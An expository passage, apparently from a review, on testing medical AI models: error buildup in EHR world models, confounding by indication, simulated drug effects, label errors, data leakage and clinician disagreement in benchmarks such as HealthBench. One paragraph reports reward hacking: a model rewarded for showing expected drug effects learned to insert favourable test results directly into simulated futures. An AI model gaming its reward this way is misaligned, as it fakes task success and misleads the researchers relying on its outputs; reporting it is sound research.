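In a long simulation, each prediction becomes part of the history for the next, so mistakes can accumulate. Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EHRWorld* on 579 hospital stays. They trained three models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on roughly 110,000 other stays from the MIMIC-IV database. At each step, the model receives the tests and treatments that the real doctors ordered. It predicts only the test results, and the treatments are added to the history.

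The researchers ran the models in two ways, first with the true history at every step and then with the models' own earlier predictions. The score below averages three measures: the share of predicted numerical results within 25% of the true value, success at telling normal from abnormal results, and accuracy on results reported in words, such as bacterial cultures.

| Model | True history | Own predictions | Share of score kept |
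|---|---|---|---|
| EHRWorld-14B | 0.839 | 0.765 | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.717 | 0.618 | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.700 | 0.551 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.678 | 0.506 | 75% |

Errors build up in every model, but more slowly in EHRWorld. Much of its lead comes from text results, where it scored 0.913 over the full stay and GPT-5.2 scored 0.553. Unlike GPT-5.2, EHRWorld had trained on the same database and could learn its usual phrases. The gap was much smaller for numerical results, where EHRWorld scored 71.6% and GPT-5.2 scored 67.4%. The general-purpose models in the table are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

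This test can't establish that EHRWorld simulates how patients respond to treatment, as Mu and colleagues say it does. At the start of the stay, the model receives the diagnoses from the discharge summary, including some the doctors hadn't yet made. The doctors' orders are informative too, since a new antibiotic suggests that someone suspected an infection.

The simulated patient also receives the treatments recorded for the real patient. If the real patient's potassium fell dangerously low and doctors gave potassium, the simulated patient gets it too, even if the model had predicted a normal level. Mu and colleagues never replaced a recorded treatment with a different one, so their results show how well the model simulates patients under the care they received, but not whether it could do so under different care.

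### Predicting the patient's state instead of the next code

Adam, Chen and colleagues argue in *The Patient is not a Moving Document* (2026) that predicting the next entry teaches a model more about documentation than about disease. They add a second training task, joint-embedding prediction, which hides half of the future entries and has the model predict an internal numerical summary of them. A slowly updated copy of the model, which can read all the entries, produces the target summary. Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and target summaries, so it does not reward the model for guessing the exact codes.

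The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, both small and old by now, on 23,319 cancer patients and 19,402 patients with suspected or confirmed blood clots in the lung. They then froze each model and fitted simple classifiers to its summary of each patient. These are the AUROCs for the Llama version on the second group:

| Outcome | Next-entry training only | With the second task | Gain |
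|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.014 |
| Death within 365 days | 0.802 | 0.810 | 0.008 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.014 |
| Readmission within 365 days | 0.674 | 0.680 | 0.006 |

Adam and colleagues say that the gain grows over longer periods, and take this as evidence that the model captures the "momentum" of a disease. But they compare 30-day readmission with 365-day mortality, and within each outcome the Llama gain shrinks with time. The second task seems to help a little, but these figures don't show that it taught the model how diseases progress. The model also can't yet simulate alternative treatments, which the researchers leave for future work.

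### Why treated patients can die more often

In one set of intensive-care records, described in *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025), 16.4% of patients who received antibiotics died, compared with 11.0% of those who didn't. The antibiotics were not killing people. Doctors give them to patients with suspected serious infections, who are more likely to die anyway. This is called confounding by indication, and an invented example shows how strong it can be:

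| | Treated: deaths / patients | Untreated: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 / 800 (30%) | 80 / 200 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 6 / 200 (3%) | 32 / 800 (4%) |
| All | 246 / 1,000 (24.6%) | 112 / 1,000 (11.2%) |

The treatment prevents a quarter of deaths in both severity groups, yet overall, treated patients die more than twice as often as untreated ones. A model can separate the groups if the record states how ill each patient was, but not if the doctor judged severity at the bedside and never wrote it down.

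A model that raises a patient's predicted risk after seeing a treatment may still forecast well, because a doctor's decision to treat is a sign of danger. But if the model is used to predict what would happen without the treatment, it may wrongly predict that the patient would be safer, because untreated patients in its data usually were.

Feng and colleagues set out two conditions for answering such questions from records. The record must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and similar patients must have had a real chance of receiving either option. If every patient above a certain creatinine level gets dialysis, the data can't show what happens to such patients without it. If either condition fails, more data of the same kind or a larger model won't fix the problem.

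### Changing the treatment in a simulation

Sainsbury and colleagues tested directly whether a model had learned drug effects. For each comparison, they made two copies of each of 500 intensive-care patients' histories, inserted a drug into one copy and a comparator into the other, and simulated hundreds of futures from each. They blocked other drugs of the same class to keep the two arms separate.

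| Drug inserted | Simulated result | Does it fit the drug's known effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Slower blood clotting | Yes |
| Steroid | Higher blood sugar | Yes |
| Diuretic | Lower potassium | Yes |
| Furosemide instead of spironolactone | Lower potassium | Yes |
| Vasopressor (raises blood pressure) | 6.9 points more deaths | No, reflects sicker patients |
| Statin in sepsis | 0.4 points fewer deaths | Unclear, a trial found no benefit |
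| Insulin | Higher blood sugar | No |
| Any anticoagulant | Slightly faster clotting | No |
| Steroid in sepsis | 1.4 points more deaths | No |
| Statin | Slightly higher blood sugar | No, by the study's standard |

The insulin result is the clearest failure. Doctors give insulin to patients with high blood sugar, so the model learned that the two go together and got the effect backwards. (The last row is debatable, since long-term statin use does raise blood sugar slightly.)

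The paper counts six of the ten directions as correct, including the vasopressor result, because that result matches a known pattern in the data. This is a fair test of whether the model learned the records, but not of whether it learned pharmacology. Guessing the direction would give about four to six correct out of ten, so neither count is better than chance. In a wider set of 26 overlapping comparisons, 20 were correct, which is unlikely to be luck, although many of the effects were close to zero.

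A second experiment suggests that the correct answers were not just luck. The researchers shuffled the order of events in each patient's history before inserting the drug. The effect of steroids on blood sugar fell by half (from 0.155 to 0.077, measured in fifths of the normal spread of results), and so did the effect of diuretics on potassium. The false effect of insulin hardly changed. The model apparently used the patient's course for the two real drug effects and a general association for the false one. With 200 patients and only one false effect tested, the result is promising but not firm.

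The team also tried to train an earlier version to give better answers by rewarding simulations that showed the expected drug effects. The number of effects in the correct direction fell from three out of three to none. The model had learned to insert favourable test results directly into the simulated futures of treated patients.

FlatASCEND has 14.5 million parameters, far fewer than Curiosity-0826-4B. A larger model may well do better on effects that can be learned from the record, but the insulin problem would remain wherever the record omits the reason for treatment.

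Changing the patient instead of the treatment is easier, but the result can be just as hard to interpret. In *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026), Akagi and colleagues used a similar Tokyo model to simulate 195 COVID-19 admissions with some patient details altered. As expected, worse kidney function led to more deaths and fewer prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir. Medical advice at the time was to use remdesivir cautiously in such patients, so the drop in prescriptions shows that the model learned what doctors do, but it isn't evidence about whether the drug would have helped. Adding 15 years to a patient's age also raised mortality, but had no consistent effect on remdesivir use or long stays, both of which the researchers had expected to increase.

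### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician in *Nature Medicine*, starting the best-known argument about learning treatment decisions from patient records. The system recommended doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which sequences of decisions tend to end well, in this case with the patient's survival. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

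Confounding could explain why patients who received the system's recommended doses survived more often. If the system tends to recommend moderate doses, and doctors give very high doses mainly to dying patients, then patients who received the recommended doses will do better whatever effect the doses had.

In the same journal in 2019, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues asked more generally whether such systems have all the information that doctors acted on. They also warned that huge datasets can contain very little relevant evidence. If doctors agree with the system half the time and a patient's care involves ten decisions, only about one patient in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰) will have received the system's full plan. A database of 10,000 patients would then include only about ten whose outcomes show how well the plan works.

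According to Feng and colleagues, the dispute helped shift the field's focus from accurate forecasting to what would support a treatment decision. One result is wider use of target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter and when treatment would start, and then follow that plan as closely as possible when analysing the records. This prevents some errors, but it can't recover a reason for treatment that nobody recorded.

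Other researchers look for those reasons in clinical notes. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) starts from the finding that mechanical ventilation appears to increase deaths in every intensive-care database examined, even after adjusting for the recorded measurements. The researchers searched the notes for differences between similar patients who did and did not receive ventilation, and found plausible ones, such as fluid around the lungs. But the notes mention even this important condition for only a minority of patients, so adjusting for it corrects only part of the error.

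Few systems have convincingly compared treatments. *Medical world models in healthcare* screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of a model that learns how a patient's state changes. Most of the work it reviews uses past data or has not reached patients. The review treats forecasting, simulating a treatment and comparing treatments as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. Delphi-2M, for example, has good evidence for forecasting, but its developers warn against using its predictions to decide how to change a patient's future health.

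## What happens to the tests when records and outcome labels are wrong?

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's output with a reference standard, an outcome, answer or expert judgement that researchers treat as correct. Many reference standards come from patients' records, and so do the model's inputs. Errors in those records often make a good model look worse than it is, but they can also make a poor model look excellent if the model and the reference standard share the same mistake.

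### Where errors enter

The invented patient with diabetes can illustrate six common kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Effect on a test |
|---|---|---|
| A billing code stands in for a diagnosis | Staff enter a lung cancer code while doctors are still investigating the cough | A patient without cancer counts as a case |
| A note contains copied text | The November note still lists metformin | The correct answer, "no longer taking it", may count as wrong |
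| Tests are missing | The record has no kidney results before June 2023 | The kidneys count as healthy until then |
| A date is wrong | A chest scan appears under the date of a later report | A nodule's doubling time comes out wrong |
| An entry's date is earlier than anyone knew of it | The laboratory reports the June kidney result on the 14th, but the record dates it the 12th | The model receives the result two days early |
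| Nobody tested for the disease | The patient has anaemia, but no doctor has ordered a blood count | A correct warning counts as a false alarm |

Billing codes are a particular problem because researchers often use them as diagnoses. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that coders usually assign them for payment after the patient has gone home, without noting when a doctor made the diagnosis. Codes may omit a condition, exaggerate it, or record a disease that doctors were only considering.

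Labels can also come from the wrong part of a patient's history. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) examines a set of chest X-rays in which each patient's labels came from a single hospital admission. All 6,074 patients with more than one X-ray had identical labels on every image, even when the images were taken years apart. A model could therefore read a clear X-ray correctly and be scored as wrong for missing a disease that the patient developed later.

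### Diseases that nobody looked for

Records can't easily show what they are missing, because doctors mostly test people they already have reason to worry about. UK Biobank offers a way round this, since it tested every participant's blood at enrolment. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared those results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. The first two columns cover people whose blood values were in the disease range:

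| Condition | No record of it at enrolment | Of these, recorded within five years | Cases missed by training on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% | 26% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% | 23% |
| Anaemia | 62% | 31% | 29% |

For the last column, the researchers trained one model on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results. They then used each model to select 10% of the people without a recorded diagnosis for testing. The model trained on diagnoses found about a quarter fewer people with abnormal values. Both models were of the same type as XGBoost, but training a more powerful model on the same diagnoses would still push it to predict who gets diagnosed rather than who is ill.

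One abnormal blood test does not establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to act on a borderline result. Some of the abnormal values were temporary. Among people with anaemia-range values who had no diagnosis by a repeat assessment a few years later, only 26% were still in that range. But judgement about borderline results doesn't explain all the missing diagnoses, because even when haemoglobin was at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, only 54% of people had a record of anaemia within five years.

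Recording also depended on whether people had been tested. Among people with diabetes-range values, 99% of those who had taken the standard blood sugar test in the previous year already had a record of diabetes, compared with 39% of those who had not. Part of this gap arises because doctors keep testing patients after diagnosing them.

For diabetes, the difference between the two models came entirely from non-white participants. The model trained on blood results found 89% of the unrecorded cases in this group, compared with 32% for the other model. But it also recommended testing 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis, and only about 3% of those it selected had diabetes-range values.

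The choice of label can change which model scores higher. For anaemia, Jeong and colleagues compared the model trained on blood results with one trained on diagnoses from the following five years. The blood-result model's AUROC was 0.08 higher when they scored both models against the blood results, but 0.06 lower against the later diagnoses.

A disease may be present before its first recorded diagnosis. Among people whose first record of diabetes came in the year after enrolment, 48% already had diabetes-range values at enrolment. A model that appears to predict diabetes a few months ahead may often be detecting existing disease.

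### Information from the future

A model's score can be very high but meaningless when its input includes information that nobody had at the time of the prediction. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, using 422,534 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. They trained three standard models, including logistic regression and XGBoost, to predict death in hospital from only the admission's diagnosis codes, and the best AUROC was 0.976.

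Coders finalise these codes after discharge, so the models used information that would not be available for a prediction made during the stay. Some of the most influential codes were for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. A code for a scratched cornea also ranked highly in one model, perhaps because staff take the time to document minor injuries only when a patient is fairly stable.

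MIMIC's documentation warns against using the codes to predict something within the same admission. Yet of 92 frequently cited studies that used MIMIC for such predictions, 37 (40.2%) included the codes. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, but they could not check.

Other leaks are easier to overlook. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) studies a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. It reports that the model's previous version had received each patient's total length of stay as an input, which nobody knows until discharge. The researchers replaced all their earlier results.

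Some timing errors matter less. In the intensive-care data for *TWICE* (2026), 10.15% of notes had timestamps earlier than their creation. *TWICE* changed every note's timestamp to the time when staff first filed it and retrained a simple comparison model. The model's average AUROC went from 0.8444 to 0.8434, a change no larger than the difference between two training runs. However, the input included only each note's type, not its text, so a misdated note could reveal very little.

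Progress notes often hint at a planned discharge before it happens, and *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that timestamp filters miss such hints. Doctors' orders also pass these filters, so a model can still rely on the doctor's suspicion behind an order, such as the one for the invented patient's chest CT.

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should test for this separately. It cites an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. In a similar test, an updated version's AUROC fell only slightly, from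 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the first model's drop doesn't measure exactly how much its performance depended on doctors' judgment.

### Two ways to label a lung cancer

*Traj-CoA* checked its lung cancer diagnoses against a state registry. For TrajOnco, Zeng and colleagues required two diagnosis codes within two months, after at least six months with none. The two-code rule is common. The Sentinel Initiative, which monitors the safety of medical products for the US Food and Drug Administration, used it to identify new cases of 19 types of cancer.

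Setoguchi, Solomon and colleagues (2007), in *Agreement of diagnosis and its date for hematologic malignancies and solid tumors*, compared such rules with Pennsylvania's cancer registry. Their data covered 157,310 people aged 65 or over, with insurance claims from 1997 to 2000. The results for lung cancer were:

| Rule | Share of registry cancers found | Share of flagged patients with a registry cancer |
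|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis code | 86.7% | 45.2% |
| Two codes within two months | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Codes combined with evidence of cancer care, such as a biopsy or chemotherapy | 56.4% | 75.9% |

The two-code rule has a specificity of 99.5%, meaning that it correctly clears 99.5% of people without lung cancer. It wrongly flagged the other 0.5%, about 700 people, and found about 1,380 real cases. Because lung cancer is rare, roughly one in three people the rule flagged did not have it according to the registry.

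These figures are old and may not apply to the hospital records that TrajOnco used. The registry may also have missed some real cancers. Results elsewhere vary a lot. In two Japanese hospitals, *Validity of claims‐based algorithms for selected cancers in Japan* found that about 73% of the new cancers identified from claims were correct, but that claims identified fewer than a quarter of all new cancers. An Australian study, *Identifying incident colorectal and lung cancer cases in health service utilisation databases*, found that hospital codes were less complete and less timely for lung cancer than for colorectal cancer, and that adding death records helped.

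The diagnosis dates are more reassuring. The National Cancer Institute's *Agreement Between the SEER & Medicare Claims Regarding the Month of Diagnosis* compares insurance claims with US cancer registries. The first claim came in the same month as the registry's diagnosis in 72.2% of cases, and more than six months later in only 0.8%. TrajOnco's input stopped a year before the first cancer code, so late coding would rarely have let data from after the diagnosis into the input.

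### When the errors are independent

Label errors change a model's measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that it flags. Suppose the model and the label make their mistakes independently, so that among people with the disease, and likewise among people without it, a wrong label doesn't make a wrong prediction any more likely. Then:

apparent sensitivity = [π × Se_L × Se_M + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_L) × (1 − Sp_M)] / [π × Se_L + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp_L)]

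Here π is the share of patients who have the disease, Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, L is the label and M is the model. The denominator is the share of all patients who have a positive label, and the numerator is the share who have both a positive label and a warning from the model.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 10% have the disease. The label has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and the model scores 90% on both.

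- The label is positive for 900 of the 1,000 ill patients and, wrongly, for 180 of the 9,000 healthy ones, or 1,080 in all.
- The model flags 810 of those 900 and 18 of those 180, or 828 in all.
- Its apparent sensitivity is 828 / 1,080, or about 77%.

The model catches 90% of true cases but appears to catch only 77%. Nearly all of this gap comes from the 180 healthy people wrongly labelled positive, because the model correctly clears most of them and they are then counted as missed cases. The model's apparent specificity hardly changes, at 89%, because the 100 ill patients wrongly labelled negative are a small share of the nearly 9,000 people with that label.

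### When the model and the label share errors

The same label can also flatter the model. Suppose all 180 false labels come from notes that wrongly mention the disease, and the model reads those notes too. It flags all 180 and gets credit for each one. In the worst case, the 100 ill patients whom the label misses are also exactly the 100 whom the model misses, because their records contain no sign of the disease. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are 90% in every row:

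| Pattern of errors | Labelled cases flagged | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 828 of 1,080 | 77% |
| The model repeats the label's false positives | 990 of 1,080 | 92% |
| The model also misses the same ill patients | 1,080 of 1,080 | 100% |

The X-ray data described earlier could produce this effect. Its 29,083 images had only 9,821 distinct sets of values from patients' records, and nearly every set belonged to one patient. If some of a patient's images are in the training data and others are in the test data, a model can recognise the patient and copy the label, whether or not the label is right.

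Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their code-based labels contain errors, and suggest that TrajOnco would probably score higher against a registry. This would follow if the errors were independent. Wrongly labelled cases would then rank no higher than controls, and the apparent AUROC would be a weighted average of the true value and 0.5:

apparent AUROC = share of cases that are real × true AUROC + share that are not × 0.5

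If the 66% from Pennsylvania applied here, TrajOnco's reported AUROC of 0.785 for lung cancer would imply a true AUROC of about 0.93. That is hard to believe for a prediction made a year ahead on patients matched by age and sex. The rule may be more accurate in the newer data, or its errors may not be independent of TrajOnco's predictions. A smoker with COPD and a suspicious nodule could easily receive two lung cancer codes during an investigation that finds no cancer. TrajOnco would probably rate the same patient as high risk, and the test would count that as correct. Without checking the labels against a registry, nobody can tell whether the reported AUROC is too low or too high.

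### Why outcomes are a poor judge of reasoning

Even an accurate outcome label records only what happened, not how likely it was. If a doctor correctly estimates that patients have a 20% risk of a stroke, about four in five of them will not have one.

Suppose a second doctor misreads the record and puts the same patient's risk at 5%. When no stroke follows, as in 80% of such cases, the squared error is 0.04 for the first doctor and 0.0025 for the second, so the worse estimate gets the better score. Over many patients, the first doctor has the lower average error, 0.160 compared with 0.183, because the second is penalized more heavily for the strokes that do occur.

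A large test can therefore be used to distinguish good estimates from bad ones, but not sound reasoning from a shortcut. Selecting individual explanations by outcome, as Traj-Evolve's training did, is even riskier, because it would discard a sound argument that a patient's risk was low whenever the patient had the event anyway.

A correct warning that a patient is deteriorating can look false in the outcome data because doctors treated the patient in time or because the problem resolved by itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a patient whose recovery has departed from the expected course three days after major pancreatic surgery. A model that detected this would be right about the patient's state at the time, even if no complication followed.

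### Remedies and their costs

Yang and colleagues propose having clinicians review a sample of records as they stood at the time. For the pancreatic surgery patients, reviewers would see only what was available by 6 a.m. on the third day, without knowing who later developed complications or what the model had predicted. Of the remedies here, only this one directly tests a judgement about the patient's state at the time. The review takes a lot of clinicians' time, and reviewers can't find a disease that left no trace in the record.

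A small review also leaves wide uncertainty. In the worked example, suppose reviewers check 100 of the 1,080 patients with positive labels and confirm 83. The share of all positive labels that are correct could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 90%. Correcting the apparent sensitivity of 77% with those figures gives a true sensitivity between about 84% and 98%. This correction is valid only if the errors are independent.

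Linking records to a registry gives better labels for far more patients, but only for diseases that have registries. It also requires identifying details, such as the Social Security numbers, sex and dates of birth that Setoguchi and colleagues used, which many research databases remove. Registries have gaps too. The researchers estimate that if theirs had missed a fifth of all lymphomas, and their preferred rule had caught those cases, the share of the rule's lymphoma flags that were correct would rise from about 56% to 74%.

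Ramadan and colleagues recommend giving a model only the items that the EHR had stored by the time of the prediction, so that no later information leaks in. Flags that mark a diagnosis as "present on admission" can't replace storage times, because coders add both the flags and the diagnosis codes afterwards. MIMIC doesn't include storage times for its diagnosis codes, so researchers who follow this advice have to drop all codes from the current admission, even for conditions such as diabetes that the doctors knew about from the start. Codes from earlier admissions can replace some of them.

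A sensitivity analysis, which repeats a test under different assumptions, takes much less work. Moving the notes in *TWICE* was one example. Jeong and colleagues did another by using a stricter definition of anaemia, a haemoglobin level below 11 g/dL. The model trained on records found 48% fewer cases than the one trained on blood results, compared with 29% fewer under the original definition, so borderline values did not explain the gap. However, a sensitivity analysis covers only the errors that researchers think of.

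### A benefit of AI that shrank on rescoring

Researchers can also keep the original answers and score them again against an independent standard, as Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély did in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (November 2026). Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from an AI classifier and once without, four weeks apart. The classifier was ResNet-18, a small, old image network, and the researchers chose the images so that it would be right only 70% of the time.

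The researchers first scored the students against the labels from the public repository that supplied the images. Then one radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded the images without seeing those labels. This panel judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to label, and the researchers excluded those images from the main rescoring.

| Reference standard | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Statistically significant? |
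|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels, 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Panel's labels, 27 images | 78.4% | 80.8% | No, in the main analysis |

The benefit of AI halved, from 4.9 points to 2.4. Much of this drop came from removing images rather than correcting labels. The students had also recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, so their accuracy before and after can be compared more directly. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy by 4.9 points on all 50 images. On the 27 clearer images, the gain was 2.5 points with the repository's labels and 1.5 with the panel's. On the 23 images where the panel thought there was no clear answer, the gain was 7.7 points with the repository's labels.

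The benefit was no longer significant when the researchers kept all 50 images and relabelled the uncertain ones, whether as healthy or as diseased.

Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the classifier had learned the repository's labelling errors, even though it was trained on the repository's labels. The classifier matched the repository's grade on 61% of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that grade, and on 82% of the others. If it had learned the repository's mistakes, it should have matched the repository more often on the disputed images.

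The panel's grades are not necessarily better. Its three members agreed little before discussing the images (kappa 0.181 on the five-point scale), and their grades tended to be higher than the repository's. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the apparent benefit depended on which experts supplied the labels.

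## What counts as correct when clinicians disagree or usual practice is wrong?

Doctors often disagree, so the choice of experts can affect any test that scores a model against doctors' opinions, not just the knee X-ray study. Collecting more opinions helps when errors are individual slips, but it can't correct a mistake that most doctors share.

### How HealthBench collects doctors' judgements

HealthBench tests language models on 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), OpenAI built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. Physicians wrote a separate checklist for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that checklist items can add or subtract points. GPT-4.1 normally decides whether a response meets each item.

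To check this grader, OpenAI also collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians. For each verdict, a physician read a conversation and a response, then marked one of 34 shared criteria, such as whether the response was free of factual errors, as met or not met. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. *Position* shows how little this guarantees, using the 5,105 cases about factual accuracy:

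| | Both physicians: accurate | Physicians split | Both physicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| GPT-4.1: inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

Nobody checked the facts independently, so even if GPT-4.1 was right whenever both physicians agreed with it, its accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 100%. The table also shows that GPT-4.1 passed 246 (55%) of the 451 responses in which both physicians found a factual error, a weakness that overall agreement hides.

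### Where the disagreement comes from

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 verdicts and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They would often have agreed by chance, because 77% of the verdicts were "met". Correcting for this gives a kappa of only about 0.36, if every case is treated as having two physicians.

The researchers then divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Replacing a few unusual raters would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

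The 81.8% includes both disagreement about the same response and real differences between good and bad responses, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. For pairs of yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same response therefore makes up roughly 60% of the variance, and real differences between responses make up around 20 points of the 81.8%.

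For 8,526 of the cases, a separate group of physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01). But these labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't seem to adjust for which criterion the physicians were judging, and criteria about seeking more context had the highest disagreement rate of any group (30.0%). Differences between criteria may therefore explain part of the gap.

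The doctors were judging whether a response met a criterion, so the result also does not show that doctors agree on what to do when the medicine is uncertain. Two doctors could agree that a response explained the uncertainty well and still choose different treatments.

Clinicians still disagree when they grade responses from better models. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of Chinese physicians graded the same responses from 11 models. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was among the highest for GPT-5.2 and lowest for Kimi K2.5, though newer models have since overtaken both.

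The HealthBench analysis suggests first checking whether a test question about a patient's trajectory contains enough information. If a question asks whether the growing nodule needs a biopsy but leaves out the scan dates, one doctor may assume the scans were a year apart and say yes, while another assumes three years and says no. Both may be reasoning well, and adding the dates could resolve the disagreement.

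Test writers could have reviewers list missing facts before they answer, then either add those facts or accept a request for them as a correct response. Test writers shouldn't remove every gap, because real records have gaps and noticing them is part of good reasoning. Some doctors should also judge the same case twice. Nobody did this for HealthBench, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from individual doctors contradicting themselves. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

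### How disagreement limits a score

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, use a biased coin to explain how disagreement among experts limits the score an expert can expect. If a share *p* of experts choose the majority answer to a question, another expert with similar training should also choose it with probability *p*. On 100 yes-or-no questions, that expert can expect to score 90 if *p* is 0.9, 60 if *p* is 0.6, and 50 if *p* is 0.5, which is the same as guessing at random. When *p* is 0.6, the expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80.

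They tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same images. These are the accuracy figures for spotting support devices, such as tubes:

| Labelling radiologists who agreed | Images | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
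| 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

On the disputed images, the models look almost as good as radiologists. On the images with a clear answer, they are 26 points worse. (Both models are well behind the best of late 2026.)

The result for an enlarged heart is less clear. Elangovan and colleagues stress a gap of 0.35 between the radiologists and Gemini 3 in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, on the images where all five radiologists agreed. But only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, and the gap in plain accuracy was 7 points.

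An older model showed a similar pattern in skin disease. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap*, counted how often the right condition was among the top three suggestions. In one dataset, dermatologists led the AI by 92% to 82% when a panel was unanimous, but they were about level (62% and 63%) when the panel completely disagreed. In a second dataset, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 points to 11.

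Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of expert agreement whenever experts score poorly. This is better than keeping only the cases on which experts agree, which may be too easy to separate good models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking led GPT-4o by 67.2% to 32.0% on all of HealthBench, but only by 95.7% to 88.7% on a subset validated by at least two physicians. Reporting by level also requires more than two opinions per case, since two doctors can only agree or disagree.

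### Ways to combine several opinions

The simplest method is a majority vote, which hides how close the vote was. *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* takes the most common answer from 228 anaesthetists as the consensus on how fit each of 20 imaginary patients was for surgery. For seven patients, fewer than 55% of the anaesthetists chose that answer. A model that gave the second most common answer would still count as wrong.

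Discussion can reveal a mistake, such as a doctor missing a line in the record, but it can also let a confident colleague sway the group. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) suggests deciding in advance what disagreement would mean for each criterion. Reviewers should settle any disagreement about whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, because that question has a right answer. Doctors can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, so the range of views should stay in the data.

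When two doctors disagree, a third often breaks the tie. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one further rating settled 91.6% of the 2,770 answers that earlier ratings had left unresolved. Tie-breaking gives each answer a label, but as Elangovan and colleagues point out, the tie-breaker's view is just one more opinion, and another tie-breaker might choose differently.

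A third method keeps the full distribution of opinions, as Script Concordance scoring does when it gives partial credit. This shows when a case was borderline, but it also counts every doctor equally, including any who are usually wrong about this kind of case.

Dawid and Skene's model, published in 1979, instead estimates each rater's error rates. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, set out the mathematics. Let π_k be the share of cases whose true answer is k, and θ_j(r | k) the chance that rater j answers r when the truth is k. Then:

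P(truth is k | ratings) = π_k × θ₁(r₁ | k) × … × θ_J(r_J | k) / (the same product, summed over every possible answer)

The method never sees the truth. It works out the error rates and the likely answers together, from patterns of agreement across many cases.

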